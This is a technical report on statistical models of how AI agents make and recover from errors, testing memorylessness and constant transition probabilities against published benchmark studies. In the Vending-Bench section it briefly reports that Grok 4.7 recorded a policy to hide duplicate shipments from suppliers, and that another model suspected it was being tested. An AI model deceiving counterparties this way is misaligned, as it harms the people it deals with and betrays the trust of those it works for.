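The memorylessness assumption seems a poor fit for a language model, because the model reads its whole context before every action. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) still models reasoning as a Markov chain, but concedes that a first-order chain only approximates such a system. Guo reports that on natural tasks the formulas had the right shape, but their constants could be off by a factor of two or three.

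A Markov model with a few states, such as "clean" and "error", assumes that once we know the current state, the rest of the history doesn't help predict what comes next. Dhodapkar and Pishori make a weaker claim for their risk levels, that they hold enough history for a memoryless model to be a reasonable approximation. The assumption would be true by definition if the state were the agent's full context together with everything it can affect, such as files, databases and web pages, because apart from chance the next step depends on nothing else. But the context grows at every step, so such a state almost never occurs twice, and nobody can estimate a transition probability from one visit.

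### When states can be merged

Suppose the detailed process is a Markov chain, and we sort its states into groups. The groups form a Markov chain of their own, whatever state the run starts in, exactly when

P(next state is in B | current state is x) is the same for every x in A

for every pair of groups A and B. A chain that meets this condition is *lumpable*. The theorem comes from Kemeny and Snell, and *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates it with their weather chain for the Land of Oz, which has sun, rain and snow. Rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather" because swapping them leaves the transition matrix unchanged.

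Errors are rarely so interchangeable. Take an agent that makes two types of error equally often. Visible errors produce an error message, and hidden ones do not:

```
                to clean    to visible    to hidden    to failure
from clean      0.97        0.015         0.015        0
from visible    0.55        0.40          0            0.05
from hidden     0.15        0             0.80         0.05
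```

This four-state chain is memoryless. If we merge the two error types, the condition fails, because a run recovers with probability 0.55 from one and 0.15 from the other. The chance of recovery from the merged state then depends on how long the run has been there:

| Steps already spent in error | Chance of recovery at the next step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 15% |

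No single error becomes harder to repair, but the visible errors disappear first, so an error that remains after ten steps is almost certainly hidden. An assessor who saw only the merged labels and estimated the probabilities by dividing counts would get q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the same values as for the recovering agent in the earlier examples.

A second-order chain would not fully capture how long an error has lasted, since the last two labels are "error, error" whether the error is two steps old or ten. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) points out that some chains have no useful grouping of states that becomes Markov with a fixed longer memory. *Inference of higher order substitution dynamics by Markov chain lumping* (2008) states that the lumpability condition never holds exactly in practice. It is therefore more useful to ask how badly the condition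 fails for an agent, and for which forecasts.

### How long errors last

One test needs only the durations of errors. In a memoryless error state, a run leaves with the same probability p = r + b at every step, so

P(error lasts more than k steps) = (1 − p)^k

This is the *geometric distribution*. It also holds for recovered errors alone, because the share of exits that are recoveries, r/(r + b), is the same at every step. The test therefore needs only data on how long recoveries took.

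*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents such a dataset, ReInBench, built from 1,259 agent runs containing 1,403 errors. In 986 of the runs, agents operated browsers and desktop applications by mouse and keyboard. In the other 273, an agent based on GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites. Two language models labelled the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label.

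Duan and colleagues define self-recovery as the agent resolving an error through its own later reasoning and actions, without outside help. Each error's label includes a recovery criterion, which is an observable state that would show that the error, or the obstacle it created, was gone. The agent can meet the criterion by fixing the error or by working around it. It doesn't have to finish the task or show that it noticed the error, and in 172 of the 725 recoveries it showed no sign of noticing. This definition is close to what r represents in the absorbing chain, much closer than next-step correctness or eventual success.

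| Model | Tasks | Errors | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Computer use | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Computer use | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 201 | 32.8% |

The three computer-use agents attempted mostly the same tasks. They ranked in the same order on the tasks where all three made errors, at 43.8%, 64.4% and 52.7%.

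The median recovery took two steps in computer-use tasks, but the longest took 78. If recovery times followed a geometric distribution with a median of two, the chance of recovery at each step would be at least 0.29, since otherwise more than half of the errors would last beyond two steps. Even at that minimum, the chance that an error lasts more than 77 steps is 0.707^77, or about one in 390 billion. A recovery that long would still be very unlikely among the 600 that Duan and colleagues could time. On websites, the median was three steps and the longest recovery took 48. The same calculation gives a chance of about one in 50,000 for each error, and the sample had only 66.

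One recovery of 78 steps could be a labelling mistake, particularly as the guidelines count repeated failed attempts as a single error. But the errors that never recovered also suggest that the chance of recovery is not constant. If it were, a median recovery time of two steps would leave at most about one error in a thousand open after 20 steps. Yet 45% of the computer-use errors had not recovered when the run ended. Some of them may have become permanent, or occurred just before the end, but it is unlikely that nearly all did. More likely, agents repair some errors almost at once and others slowly or never.

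A mixture of error types can explain the long tail, and so can a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Cut-offs cannot, because they remove long recoveries from the data. These durations rule out a single recovery rate for all errors, but each type of error may or may not be memoryless by itself.

ReInBench also allows a more direct test of the "error" label. If the label carried all the relevant information, nothing else in the record would help predict recovery. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor on the task and up to five steps of the run, ending at the error. Its predictions were correct for 74% to 77% of held-out errors, depending on the agent. Always guessing each agent's more common outcome would have been correct for about 56% to 67%. The label therefore omits information that helps predict recovery, though perhaps only the difficulty of the task.

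### Does one recovery help with the next error?

In the three-state model, a run that has just repaired an error has the same prospects as one that has never made an error. An agent that learned from its mistakes would violate this assumption, and splitting the error state would not fix the problem.

To look for such learning, Duan and colleagues paired each error the agent recovered from with every later error in the same run that began after the recovery. The agent recovered from the later error in 76.0% of the 200 pairs where both errors were the same type, and in 47.5% of the 413 pairs where the types differed. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time.

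Differences in difficulty between error types could produce this pattern even if agents learn nothing. Every pair starts with an error that the agent recovered from, so the first error is more likely than usual to be of an easy type. If it is, the second error in a same-type pair is easy too. Suppose agents learn nothing and errors are split evenly between two types, one with a 91% recovery rate and the other with a 32% rate. The expected recovery rate for the second error is then 76% in same-type pairs and 47% in different-type pairs, almost exactly what Duan and colleagues found.

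They also report that 79.4% of later recoveries in same-type pairs took no more steps than the earlier one, against 52.5% in different-type pairs. But ties are common when most recoveries take a step or two, so two independent draws from a geometric distribution with a median of two would satisfy "no more steps" about 59% to 67% of the time. The figure for all pairs, 63.5%, falls within that range. The same-type figure is above it, but easy types would also raise that figure because nearly all their recoveries take one step.

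Duan and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may contribute to the difference in speed. A better comparison would take later errors of one type, on similar tasks, and test whether the agent recovers from them more often when it has already repaired an error of that type. Without that comparison, the 76.0% figure is weak evidence of memory.

### Experiments that change the history

Experimenters can avoid the problem of difficulty by changing what the agent reads about its past and keeping the task the same.

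*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* contains the best-known experiment of this kind. A language model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. At every turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as right if it added the correct number, even if the previous total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically count again.

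The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was also true of larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect after a correct history but got worse as the share of errors rose. In the Markov chain, this means q depended on how many errors the run already contained, which the label for the current state does not include.

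Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They did not refer to earlier answers in their reasoning. Most current agents use models that reason, so the problem may no longer affect them.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Contextual Drag* that models do worse on a problem when their context contains a failed attempt at it. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions, told them to check these first, and compared the results with a fresh start. On hard problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, one wrong solution cut the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65% to 41% and that of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. The strongest models lost much less accuracy. Across four sets of contest problems, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's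 accuracy by at most about six points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most four.

The number of earlier mistakes matters too. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models became more likely to repeat mistakes from their context as the number of those mistakes grew.

These are question-and-answer tasks, with no external environment for an error to damage. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks closer to real agent work. They paused runs partway through, saved the exact state of the environment, edited the record of the run, and let a model continue from that state.

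The first experiment used 319 runs in which an agent filling in a plan had entered a wrong value. Starting from the unedited record, the models got 50% of the next few entries right by the end. A truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the right value raised this to 66%, while a note of the same length with no content made no clear difference. When the record was edited to show the agent entering the right value, the figure fell from 50% to 44%, because the plan still held the wrong one. Each run was in the error state with the same error in all four versions.

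In the second experiment, an agent in AppWorld had just changed a database. Pakhomov and colleagues varied separately whether the change was really there and whether the record reported success. The table gives the share of runs that went on to complete the whole task:

| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change is present | 49% | 38% |

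The same record helped in one world and hurt in the other. They repeated this experiment with six more models, and the pattern was clear in six of the eight models at the stricter of their two statistical thresholds. A label is therefore incomplete unless it describes both the outside world and the log. The experiments are weaker evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary use, since most models continued another model's run and the false records were artificial. But mismatches between the log and the world also arise without intervention. In the runs that supplied the first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks done, and in 393 of these the plan held a wrong value that the environment had confirmed as entered.

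Cleaning the context does not reliably restore memorylessness. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six very small models choosing among four candidate actions and found that recording a failed tool call in the context raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. Deleting the failed call and trying again led to exact repeats even more often, because the model then faced the same context that had produced the mistake.

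Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, uses a chain with one extra state for a contaminated context and estimates that the error rate per step rises by a factor of 7.1 after a failed attempt. The estimate rests on an assumed eight steps per task and on two published figures for one company's coding agent, which solved 76.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. It is not a usable measurement of memory, because two unknown error rates can always be chosen to match two such figures. Tasks that the agent can never solve would also make retries look less effective than independent attempts. Yang found that retries fell short of independent attempts by twice as much for two agents that started each attempt with no failed attempt in their context.

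### Repairs and their cost in data

If the current state is not enough, the most direct fix is to split the error state. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates syntactic errors, which the program executing the call will catch, from semantic errors, which run without raising an error message, and gives each its own recovery rate. The experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues suggest also splitting errors by whether the record reveals them. If agents do learn from recoveries, the clean state must also be split, by whether the run has already repaired an error.

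Each split leaves less data for estimating each rate. The 50 inbox runs contained 60 errors and ten permanent failures. With two equally common error types and five failures each, the relative standard error of each failure rate rises from about 30% to about 45%. A split can also add parameters that are hard to estimate separately. For example, severe errors that end quickly can lower average accuracy by as much as mild errors that last longer. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* estimates both how much an unresolved error lowers accuracy and how fast the agent recovers, and it checks whether the two can be estimated separately from the data.

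When nobody can name the error types, an assessor can define states by the age of the error, with one state for errors in their first step, one for the second, and so on up to "older than five steps". This reproduces the falling recovery rates in the two-type example without requiring the assessor to judge what is visible. However, data on the older states accumulate slowly, because at the rates in that example only about ten of 60 errors would still be open after five steps and about three after ten.

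A *semi-Markov chain* models duration more compactly. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025), a study of software timing, explains that the time spent in a state of such a chain may follow any distribution, whereas an ordinary Markov chain fixes its shape. The assessor fits a curve to the durations of errors and separately estimates how often they end in recovery or failure. If these probabilities change with the age of the error, the model needs a separate curve for each ending. A curve with two parameters, one more than the geometric distribution has, can describe many quick recoveries and a few very slow ones. Errors still unresolved at a cut-off are included in the fit as having lasted at least that long. But the estimates for long durations still depend on a handful of errors, and the model keeps no history once an error ends, so it cannot represent learning or an accumulation of past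 mistakes.

A *hidden Markov model* assumes that the run moves through unobserved states, each of which makes certain visible results more or less likely. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) uses a hidden state to summarize the recent history of an interaction and set the probability of success on the next task. A hidden state could stand for a context full of old mistakes, or for an error that the labeller missed. But the hidden states have no meaning fixed in advance, so an assessor cannot just point to one and call it "error". A hidden Markov model also needs more data than the three-state model, which has only three probabilities to estimate. With four hidden states and four kinds of visible result, there are 24, not counting those for the starting state, and quite different sets of values may fit a small dataset equally well.

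### When a failed test matters little

With enough data, a test will reject almost any simple chain, so a rejection alone is weak evidence that the forecast is wrong. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the data into segments when its tests fail, but this leaves fewer observations in each segment and may not be worthwhile. Whether to add states depends on the quantity the assessor wants to estimate.

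The agent with visible and hidden errors shows the difference. Here are its true values, next to the forecasts of the three-state chain that merges the two types:

| Quantity | Merged chain | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps to permanent failure | 220 | 220 |
| Risk of permanent failure within 100 steps | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Chance that an error already ten steps old recovers at the next step | 25% | 15% |
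| Chance that an error already ten steps old ends in permanent failure | 17% | 25% |
| Mean steps to failure if nine in ten errors are hidden | 220 | 163 |

The first two forecasts are excellent, even though the durations are not geometric and the model would fail the test with enough data. As with the inbox runs, dividing the counts gives the correct mean time to failure, whatever the shape of the distribution. The shape has almost no effect on the risk over 100 steps, because that is much longer than a typical error.

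The next two forecasts matter to a supervisor who is watching a run and deciding whether to step in. The merged chain gives an old error the same prospects as a new one, so a supervisor who relies on it may wait too long. In the last row, the agent moves to work where errors are harder to see. The agent's rates for each type of error stay the same, but the merged chain cannot represent the new mixture of types.

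Long forecasts are less reliable when the effects of past errors build up over a run. In the two-type example, the effect of an error ends when the error does. If each mistake left in the context makes the next one more likely, as in the running-total experiment, the effect grows with the length of the run. A chain fitted to the first 50 steps can then match those steps well but underestimate q at step 5,000.

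## Whether transition probabilities stay constant during a run

A forecast for step 5,000 based on the first 50 steps assumes time-homogeneity, meaning that q, r and b stay the same throughout the run. They could change for several reasons. As the context fills up, the agent has more text to search and more old mistakes to repeat, which could raise q and lower r. When the harness replaces the context with a summary, r could drop from one step to the next, because the summary may leave out an error that the agent had noticed but not yet fixed. The environment can also change, for instance when a website gets a new layout or a colleague edits the same files. A coding agent's work changes too, usually from reading files at the start to merging and deploying code at the end, so b and d may be highest near the end.

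### Falling accuracy with constant probabilities

The obvious check is whether the agent's accuracy falls during a run, but accuracy can fall while every probability stays the same. Take a chain with q = 0.05, r = 0.10 and, for simplicity, no endings. Every run starts clean, and the share of runs in error after n steps is

q/(q + r) × (1 − (1 − q − r)^n)

The share of runs that are not clean is 5% after one step, 19% after five and 33% after 30. Someone who plotted the clean runs would see their share fall from 95% to 67% and might conclude that the agent was getting worse, although only the mix of states has changed.

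Steady accuracy can be just as misleading, because the transition probabilities may still have changed. If q and r both double once the mix has settled, a third of the runs will still be in error at any time, even though working runs now enter error twice as often and errors last half as long on average.

### Comparing moves out of the same state

A test for constant probabilities should compare early and late moves out of the same state. The table shows the average results for 200 runs of 40 steps by two agents. Agent A has the constant probabilities above. Agent B has the same probabilities until step 20, when its q rises from 0.05 to 0.07.

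| | Steps 1–20 | Steps 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A: steps that began clean | 77% | 67% |
| Agent A: clean to error | 155 of 3,094 (5.0%) | 134 of 2,683 (5.0%) |
| Agent A: error to clean | 91 of 906 (10.0%) | 132 of 1,317 (10.0%) |
| Agent B: steps that began clean | 77% | 61% |
| Agent B: clean to error | 155 of 3,094 (5.0%) | 172 of 2,458 (7.0%) |
| Agent B: error to clean | 91 of 906 (10.0%) | 154 of 1,542 (10.0%) |

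Both agents become less accurate, but only B's transition probabilities change.

In 1957 the statisticians T. W. Anderson and Leo Goodman published a test of whether such a difference could be due to chance. For each starting state, the assessor counts the moves to each next state in each period, and works out what the counts would be if the probabilities were the same in every period. Agent B entered error in 327 of its 5,552 clean steps, or 5.9%. At that rate there would be about 182 errors in the early period and 145 in the late one, where the actual counts are 155 and 172. The test statistic is the sum of

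(observed − expected)² / expected

over all the counts, including those for steps that stayed clean. For agent B's clean state it comes to 9.8. If q were constant, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of datasets, so the test rejects constancy. For B's error state, and for both of A's states, it is close to zero. With T periods and m possible next states, the statistic has (T − 1)(m − 1) degrees of freedom, which set the threshold. Adding the statistics and the degrees of freedom for all starting states gives a test of the whole chain.

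A test can reject constant transition probabilities even when the agent hasn't changed. In the earlier example with visible and hidden errors, the recovery rate from the merged error state falls from 35% at the second step to about 25% later, only because hidden errors build up. Runs that last longer may also be on different tasks from those that finish early.

The test also needs a lot of data for rare moves. The inbox dataset had ten permanent failures in 200 error steps. An assessor would need about 430 error steps in each of the early and late periods, with about 65 failures in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that b doubles from 5% to 10% between them. With ten failures, finding no change in b is almost no evidence that b is constant.

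If the probabilities change at a known point, the assessor can estimate a separate matrix for each phase and multiply the matrices in order. For example, the agent with q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05 has a 64% chance of surviving 100 steps. If its q doubles after step 50, the chance falls to 53%.

### Two studies of declining success

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 steps, such as keeping track of several account balances. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, are well behind current ones. In long runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concludes that the hazard rises during a run.

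The fall in average accuracy from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third could come entirely from a changing mix of states, even if the transition probabilities stay constant. The averages pool steps from clean runs with steps from runs already in error. Mittal reports that the agents rarely recovered from a first error, so the last third must contain more steps in error than the first. If we take accuracy to be the share of clean runs, a 30-step chain with constant q = 0.155 and r = 0.12 gives the same two averages. A test of whether the probabilities stay constant would have to compare early and late steps in runs that had made no error so far.

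If q is constant and a single error is enough to spoil the final answer, the success rate should fall geometrically with the number of steps, as in p^N. In another of Mittal's results, this shape fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This is some evidence for a constant q, though the comparison included only two alternatives.

Only one task, following a hidden chain of links, let the agents choose their own tool calls, and its results were quite different. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts with eight links. A constant q would give 0.87², or 76%, with 16 links, but the model succeeded in only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B's success rate fell from 67% to zero. There were apparently just 15 attempts at each length, but these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that q rose during the run, unless longer chains were also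 harder at each step.

Mittal also tested whether the growing context caused the decline, by giving models the same operations over the same number of turns but keeping only a carried-over state and the recent history in the context. Shortening the context this way made success fall faster with length. The log-odds of success dropped by 0.69 with each doubling of the number of steps, compared with 0.44 with the full history. The growing context was therefore probably not the main cause of the decline. However, 32 short instructions fill only a small part of a modern context window, so we can't infer from this experiment what happens after thousands of steps.

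Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran a much larger study in *Beyond pass@1*, with 23,392 runs by ten open-weight models on 396 tasks. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. With the standard harness, average success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes), 59.8% on medium ones (5 to 30 minutes), 50.5% on long ones (30 minutes to 2 hours) and 52.1% on very long ones. They report that success falls faster than geometrically and suggest that agents persist in their errors.

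Their geometric prediction treats a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. They give two examples where actual success was lower. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long ones, and it solved 22%. Mistral Nemo solved 12% of medium tasks where the formula predicts 29%. Applying the same formula to all ten models gives a less consistent picture:

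| Task length | Models below the geometric prediction | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 6 | 4 |
| Long | 2 | 8 |

Mistral Nemo itself is above the prediction on long tasks, at 12% against 8%.

Persistent errors would not explain a faster fall either, because errors that cluster in the same runs make an all-correct run more likely, as in the earlier two-step example.

The main problem is that the four groups contain different tasks, so the study measures task difficulty rather than whether transition probabilities stay constant during a run. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person as long need 15 to 25. The average share of the work that agents completed fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to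 0.71 on document tasks.

The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before completing the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that errors build on one another. But a run that fails at the first part has had less time to accumulate errors than one that fails later, so the increase suggests the longer tasks were harder from the beginning.

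They also gave agents a scratchpad for notes, which the harness added to the prompt at every turn. The scratchpad helped none of the ten models on long and very long tasks, and Kimi K2.5's score fell by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the steps and context used up by writing and rereading notes. A memory tool therefore can't be assumed to keep q and r steady, although the experiment did not measure either.

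### A separate hazard for each step

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether transition probabilities stay constant during a run. It adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or took the smaller reward, which ended the run. The study includes 84,540 runs from eight models, all of them older or small.

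Taking the reward early counts as failure, so a run that has not failed can only be waiting. Waiting is therefore the only transient state, and the mix of states among runs that have not failed cannot change. This makes the hazard at each step a transition probability, equivalent to d in the absorbing chain.

Bogdanov and colleagues fitted the model

log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + effects of the model and the experimental condition

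where h is the hazard at step t. Each step has its own αₜ, so a constant hazard would mean that all the αₜ are equal. They plot the hazards but do not report a formal test of this. One could fit the model again with a single α and check whether the 19 extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would.

The pooled hazard was clearly not constant. About 6.2% of runs failed at the first step and 17.6% failed in total, so the hazard averaged only 0.7% over the other 19 steps. If it had stayed at 6.2% throughout, 72% of runs would have failed.

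Much of this early spike may come from differences between runs. The experimenters told some agents to play a child or a person who craves marshmallows, and the odds of failure at a given step were almost nine times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult. Impatient agents fail early, and the agents still running are the more patient ones, so the pooled hazard falls even if each agent's own hazard never changes. When the experimenters removed the personas, the spike shrank and the hazard became flatter.

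The results also differed between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise in the last six steps. This late rise is the study's best evidence against a constant hazard within runs, because mixing runs with different constant hazards can only make the pooled hazard fall. The rise may have occurred because the prompt told the agent how many minutes had passed. Agents in ordinary work also often know how close they are to a deadline or a step limit.

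### Runs of thousands of messages

Twenty steps is a short run by current standards. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The environment is designed to change during the run. Demand varies with the season and the weather, deliveries arrive late, and trusted suppliers go out of business.

In the original Vending-Bench, from February 2025, every model had some runs that derailed, according to the leaderboard site Steel.dev. The best models now complete the year-long run. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. In November the newer Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th and suspected throughout the year that it was being tested, according to 新智元's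 *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article.

Andon Labs observes that the top models use tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. This is evidence against the claim that every agent breaks down after enough steps. But it doesn't test whether q and r are constant, because the benchmark measures money, not errors and recoveries. An agent can make more mistakes in December than in January and still earn more because it has more stock and better suppliers. The balance also depends heavily on strategy. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the best model's result.

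An agent's own notes can change its later behaviour. In the September results, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. A single bad decision recorded this way can affect every similar situation for the rest of the run. Labelling the errors in these logs and comparing the first months with the last would be a far better test of constancy than the final balance.

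### A fresh context at every step

A system can also be designed to avoid some causes of changing probabilities. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

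GPT-4.1 mini handled each move in a separate call. Each prompt contained only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The prompt at move 900,000 therefore looked much like the prompt at move 3, with no long history and no old mistakes to copy.

To measure the error rate per step, Meyerson and colleagues gave several models randomly chosen steps from puzzles of different sizes. The rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. Every test began from a correct position, so this measured moves out of the clean state and can be compared with q but not with r.

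A constant error rate would not have been enough by itself. At one error in 1,000 steps, a million-step run would almost certainly fail. The system therefore asked for several answers at each step and accepted the first to lead by three votes. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. If the chance of a right answer is p and all wrong answers agree, the vote goes wrong with probability

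1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))³)

At p = 0.999 this is about one in a billion, which leaves a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole run. The system solved the puzzle without errors.

However, a few steps had error rates much higher than the average for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. By the same formula, a step with a 40% error rate would still go wrong 23% of the time after the vote, which is over 200 times the risk from all the ordinary steps combined. A rate that is stable on average can therefore give a poor forecast if a long run is likely to include one such step.

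The puzzle also suits this design unusually well. Its complete state fits in a few lines, the strategy is known in advance, every step is of the same kind, and only the agent's moves change the disks. Meyerson and colleagues note that work that requires new plans would involve steps with different success rates. When an agent manages an inbox, nobody can write down the whole state at each step, because it includes promises made weeks ago and what other people believe. A fresh context would have to rely on a summary, and whatever the summary leaves out could raise q or lower r.

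## Differences between tasks that imitate memory and changing risk

Tests of memorylessness and constant probabilities compare steps across many runs, usually from tasks of unequal difficulty. Pooling these runs can make an agent seem to have a memory, or a risk that changes as it works, even when every run is memoryless and has constant probabilities.

### Independent errors that look like streaks

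Suppose an agent's errors are independent within each run, with a probability of 1% per step in half of its runs and 40% in the other half. In the pooled records, an error follows 39% of errors but only 16% of correct steps. One error seems to lead to the next, although this doesn't happen in any run. The pattern appears because a run with an error is probably one of those with the 40% rate, where the next step is also more likely to be wrong.

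The size of this illusion depends on how much the error rate varies between runs. If each run has its own error rate p, all runs are equally long, and m is the average of p, the gap between the two percentages is

variance of p / (m(1 − m))

Here m is 0.205 and the variance is 0.038, which gives a gap of 23 percentage points. Because a variance is never negative, pooling runs with independent errors can make errors seem to cluster, as it may have done in TRAVERSE, but it cannot make one error seem to lower the chance of another.

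Looking back two steps helps to tell such a mixture from a real chain with the same 39% and 16%:

| Last two steps, in order | Chance of an error next, mixture | Chance of an error next, real chain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, correct | 11% | 16% |
| Error, correct | 38% | 16% |
| Correct, error | 38% | 39% |
| Error, error | 40% | 39% |

In the real chain, the risk of an error at the next step depends only on the latest step. In the mixture, it depends on the number of past errors but not their order, because an early error indicates the type of run as well as a late one does. An assessor who finds about the same risk after "error, correct" as after "correct, error" should suspect differences between runs. The usual comparison of a first-order chain with a second-order one would reject the first-order chain for the mixture, but it would not show that differences between runs were the reason.

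### Constant hazards that look like falling ones

Pooling distorts the hazard as well, because fragile runs fail first, like the impatient agents in the marshmallow experiment. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 0.001 at every step and the other half have a hazard of 0.02:

| Steps survived | Share of surviving runs on risky tasks | Pooled hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0105 |
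| 50 | 28% | 0.0063 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.0034 |
| 200 | 2% | 0.0014 |
| 500 | Under 0.01% | 0.0010 |

The pooled hazard falls by nine-tenths even though no run becomes safer. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (1985), by the demographers James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin, is the classic treatment of this effect. Demographers call a hidden difference in risk between individuals *frailty*.

Selection of this kind can even hide a rise in risk. Suppose both hazards double after step 50. Then 66% of runs survive the first 50 steps, and 69% of those survive the next 50. The second half looks slightly safer in the pooled records, even though every task has become twice as risky.

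### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

Researchers have debated whether data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, show that agents' hazards really fall. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*. They timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a logistic curve to each agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%, whereas n in this report counts an agent's steps. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work by itself, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

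In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

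A logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but does not explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents face a constant hazard of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. This is p^N with human minutes in place of steps, and it makes the 50% time horizon a half-life. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

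Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. About half of people succeeded at 1.5-hour tasks, and over 20% still succeeded at 12-hour tasks. Ord's essay gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. A constant hazard squares the rate with each doubling, which gives 0.4%, so the gap is much larger than Ord thought. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve might mix people of different ability. Ord adds in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could also make an agent's hazard seem to fall.

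Halving the hazard throughout a task doubles the horizon at every success rate only if the hazard is constant. The horizons more than double if the hazard falls during the task and less than double if it rises. The version of the essay published by Forethought incorrectly states that they double whatever the shape of the hazard. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same pace, which suggests that the shape of the success curve changed little as models improved.

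### Hamilton's falling hazards

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

success at length t = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ stretches the curve, and κ sets its shape. The hazard is constant when κ = 1, rises with t when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1. Every model had a κ below 1, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a κ of about 0.37. Hamilton concluded that agents improve as a task goes on, rather than accumulating errors and getting worse. Newer models had a better λ, but κ showed no clear trend.

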